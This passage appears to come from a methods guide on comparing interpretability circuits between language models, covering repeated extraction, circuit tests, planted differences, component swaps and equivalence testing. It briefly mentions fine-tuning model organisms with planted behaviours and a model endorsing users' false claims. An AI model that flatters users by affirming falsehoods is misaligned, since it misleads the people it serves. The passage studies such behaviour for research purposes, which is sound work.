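The next step is to run the search several times in each model, with a fresh sample of prompts each time. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and suggest keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

Three extractions per model are too few for a simple comparison of two models. If the circuits overlap more within each model than between them, a researcher can check whether this could be chance by shuffling the model labels and recalculating the overlaps. But six circuits can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so even the clearest possible result has a one in ten chance of arising when the models' circuits don't differ. With five circuits per model there are 126 ways, and that chance can fall below 1%.

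Differences in size can also create false patterns when researchers compare many models. Across the five Pythia models, circuits that took up a larger share of the edges also had more edges in common across all the word-frequency bands. The correlation was 0.96 when Makou and colleagues pooled the models, but averaged 0.01 within a single model. Researchers should therefore check whether a relationship holds within each model before using it to explain a difference between models.

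### Testing each circuit before comparing it

A comparison also depends on whether each circuit describes its own model well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests of three properties:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** after the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
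- **Minimality:** every edge matters more than edges added to the circuit at random.

Researchers applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from transformers built from short programs, so the correct circuit was known, and both passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models, and none passed the equivalence test. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the other two tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for name-copying and year completion in GPT-2 small failed all three.

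If a circuit isn't minimal, its unnecessary edges can look like differences between models. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the year-completion circuit, and a fifth of those in the name-copying circuit, without much effect on faithfulness. Suppose two models need the same 50 edges, and each published circuit adds 50 unnecessary ones that the other lacks. The two circuits would then share only 50 of 150 edges, an overlap of 0.33.

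Removing any one of the four circuits still did more damage than removing a random set of edges of the same size from the rest of the model. But for name-copying and year completion, corrupting every edge in the model did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. This happened when the corrupted edges carried activations from a corrupted prompt, but not when they carried zeros. A comparison based on removing circuits should therefore use more than one method of corruption.

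### Testing the method on known differences

If a method finds no difference between two models, the researcher needs to know whether it would have found one if one existed. Makou and colleagues tested their method on small transformers that had learned two rules. The first token of each prompt was a cue that selected the rule. With one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token that followed it. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised during training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore have different right answers.

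Makou and colleagues trained ten models, seven of which learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they checked that the rules relied on different parts of the model. Six models passed this check, meaning that turning off the attention heads in three of the four layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and turning off the MLP layers did the reverse.

The method detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Their accuracy on the other rule's prompts was 0.577, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 0.5. Their transfer efficiency was −0.056, so the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. In the main experiment on word frequency, transfer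 efficiency was at least 0.81.

The method succeeded in all six cases tested, which is good evidence that it can detect a large difference in mechanism. However, the test excluded the one model that had learned both rules without separating them cleanly, so it covered only the clearest cases. Even for those, six successes out of six are compatible with a true detection rate of about 60%. Makou and colleagues also acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether their method would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model.

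*InterpBench* (2024) is a benchmark of 86 small transformers trained so that their internal computation follows a known circuit. On these models, ACDC and EAP-IG identified the right circuits about equally well, although ACDC did much better on the copying task in the larger Pythia models. The paper recommends the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a large language model, though passing does not guarantee success there.

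Researchers can also plant a difference by fine-tuning. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) points out that it is much easier to build a pair of models with a known difference than to discover an unknown one, so built pairs can be used to check a method's findings. But planted differences may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics and found that the change in their activations revealed the topic even on unrelated text. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training, as long as the model still learns the planted behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily interpretability methods detect a planted behaviour depends strongly on how researchers trained the model.

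All of these planted differences were larger than a change in weighting. The cue selects between separate groups of components, the Clock and Pizza networks follow different formulas, and the narrowly fine-tuned models behave noticeably differently. Zhong and colleagues came closest to a graded difference when they trained networks with varying amounts of attention. As attention increased, the networks changed from Pizza to Clock, and some in between seemed to combine the two.

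A researcher can plant a small weighting difference without any training by copying a model and multiplying one head's output by 0.9 in the copy. The whole comparison is then run on the original and the copy. Repeating this with other heads and multipliers shows the smallest change that the method usually detects. Applying the multiplier only to prompts with a long aside would plant a context-dependent difference. These tests probably give a best case, because real training spreads small changes over many parts of the model.

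### Swapping parts between models

If the method can find differences of the right size, the researcher can test the suspected parts by swapping them. Swapping activations tests whether the parts carry the difference, and swapping weights tests whether training changed the parts themselves. Each result has several possible explanations:

| Result | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Both models shift towards the donor | The parts carry some of the difference |
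| Only one model shifts | The parts depend on something that the other model lacks, or other parts in that model compensate |
| Neither model shifts | The parts don't carry the difference, the models use different directions, or the test was too small |
| Both models get worse at everything | The swap disrupted the models |

The researcher should also swap randomly chosen parts of the same kind from the same layers. If those swaps change the behaviour as much as swapping the suspected parts does, the result provides little evidence about the suspected parts in particular.

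Learned features need this test too. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for confessing past faults that a dictionary finds only in the fine-tuned model. This doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses the feature, or that the original lacks a representation that could produce the same behaviour. Removing the feature from the fine-tuned model tests whether that model uses it, and adding it to the original tests whether the original has such a representation. But fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, so adding the new direction could fail even if the original has the same feature in its old direction. If adding it does produce the behaviour, the result could be another subspace illusion.

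### When a swap changes little

Suppose one model endorses a user's false claim in 34% of cases and another does so in 30%. A researcher suspects that a group of attention heads contributes to the difference, and copies their activations from the second model into the first. The first model's rate falls by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1 to 3. The researcher can't conclude from this that the heads don't matter, because the interval includes both zero and 3 points, which is three quarters of the gap.

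A small enough test will miss almost any difference, so failing to find one is not evidence of sameness. To show that an effect is negligible, the researcher needs an equivalence test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the researcher must first choose and justify the smallest effect that would matter, before seeing the data. This effect sets the upper and lower limits for the standard procedure, TOST (two one-sided tests). One test checks whether the data rule out effects at or above the upper limit, and the other does the same for effects at or below the lower limit. At the 5% level, both tests succeed only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

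Suppose only effects within 1 point count as negligible. The 95% interval extends 2 points either side of the estimate, so the standard error is 2 / 1.96, or 1.02 points. The 90% interval is then

1 ± 1.645 × 1.02, or −0.7 to 2.7.

It extends beyond 1, so the researcher can't call the effect negligible. It also includes values below 1, so the researcher can't say that the effect is large enough to matter. The result is undecided. Other intervals would have led to firmer conclusions:

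| 90% interval, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.6 | The effect is negligible |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | There is an effect, but it is negligible |
| 1.4 to 3.2 | The effect is large enough to matter |
| −0.7 to 2.7 | Undecided |

More prompts might settle the question. If the swap changes the answer on 10% of prompts, the original interval comes from about 960 prompts. If the true effect is zero, the researcher would need about 8,500 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that it is negligible. If the true effect is half a point, the researcher would need about 25,000. An effect of 1 point or more isn't negligible, so adding prompts won't show that it is.

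The undecided result suggests that the heads don't account for the whole 4-point gap, since the 95% interval stops at 3 points. But the gap is also an estimate. With 960 separate prompts for each model, the gap's 95% interval would run from about 0 to 8 points. Testing both models on the same prompts would usually narrow that interval.

The limits should reflect the size of the gap. Limits of one point are a quarter of a 4-point gap, but if the models differed by only 1 point, the same limits could label heads as negligible when they explained nearly the whole gap. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) shows how to report such a test. It compares two kinds of probe, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, and reports the limits (±0.03) and how they were chosen along with the result.

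A researcher who didn't choose limits in advance can still report which effects the data rule out. In the example, the data rule out an effect of about 2.7 points or more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes this approach and treats a result as inconclusive when the effects that remain possible are too large to ignore.

The equivalence test that Shi and colleagues use for circuits assumes that the circuit and the model are equivalent unless the data show otherwise, so a circuit is more likely to pass when it is tested on fewer prompts. They count the two as equivalent if the circuit does better than the model on 40–60% of prompts. A circuit that does better on 70% of prompts overall would still pass about nine times out of ten if it were tested on only 20. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their test misses a real difference. Failing the test is therefore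 clearer evidence than passing it.

Adding prompts also can't show that two training methods produce models with the same circuit. The researcher has to train several models with each method. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) re-examined a comparison of two ways to train image models. The average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but each method had only two training runs. If differences within ±0.01 count as equivalent, the comparison had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Reaching 80% would take about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were equally good. More test images would reduce the error within each run, but not the variation between runs.

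### Predicting behaviour in new contexts

Hypotheses that explain the existing results equally well may predict different results on prompts that nobody has tried. For the name-copying models, those are prompts where the repeated name isn't the subject. Before running these prompts, the researcher should write down what each hypothesis predicts, including the size of the effect.

Modular addition shows why comparing hypotheses works better than checking one alone. Zhong and colleagues studied two networks that answered every sum correctly, one with learned attention and one with fixed, uniform attention. In the network with fixed attention, they isolated one circle at a time and compared its logits with the Clock and Pizza formulas. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation, which might have seemed convincing by itself, but the Pizza formula explained 99%.

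They also tested the prediction that only Pizza logits depend on the distance between the inputs. Their measure of distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the right answer's logit depends mainly on that distance, and close to 1 if distance makes no difference. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other. A second measure compares how the output responds to small changes in each input. The two responses should match in a Pizza network but generally not in a Clock network. Their similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the other.

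The Pizza and Clock networks differed in accuracy only after an intervention. When the researchers restricted the Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain distances between the inputs. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, while the Clock network still got everything right. The Pizza network's circles normally compensate for one another's errors. Language models also have redundant parts, so removing the same backup parts from two models could reveal differences that don't appear in their ordinary answers.

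Even testing a clear prediction may not identify a single algorithm. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Two such networks could differ in how heavily they weight the two algorithms.

For language models, the hard part is often finding the right prompts. Barez and colleagues describe a method that gives two models the same prompts and has a language model summarise how their responses differ. It needs only the models' outputs, so it is a practical way to look for contexts worth testing. The summaries are only hypotheses, and the researcher should test them on new prompts.

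### Cost and choosing where to stop

Repeating circuit searches takes a lot of compute. Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to find 75 circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, or roughly 10 GPU-hours per circuit. At that rate, extracting five circuits from each of two models would take about 100 GPU-hours for one task. Longer prompts require more compute, and putting two worked examples in each prompt would have roughly doubled the total.

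A researcher who already suspects particular heads can avoid most of this computation. Swapping or rescaling a few heads takes only a few runs per prompt and tests the claim more directly than comparing two lists of edges. The full search is more useful when nobody knows where the difference is.

A finer level of analysis makes sense when the remaining hypotheses predict the same results for whole components but different results for the signals inside them. The researcher should choose the level that separates those hypotheses, such as connections if they differ on a signal's route, or subspaces if they differ on its content. Each new level has its own noise and errors, so the repeated extractions and known differences are needed at each one.

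Knowing which components a behaviour depends on is often enough to decide where to intervene. If replacing five heads' activations removes most of a harmful behaviour in every context that matters, a developer can use that result without knowing what signals the heads carry. Component-level evidence is also enough to choose between explanations that involve different components, as in the transformers with two rules, where turning off the attention heads or the MLP layers distinguished copying from memory. However, such evidence can't establish that two models compute a behaviour in the same way.
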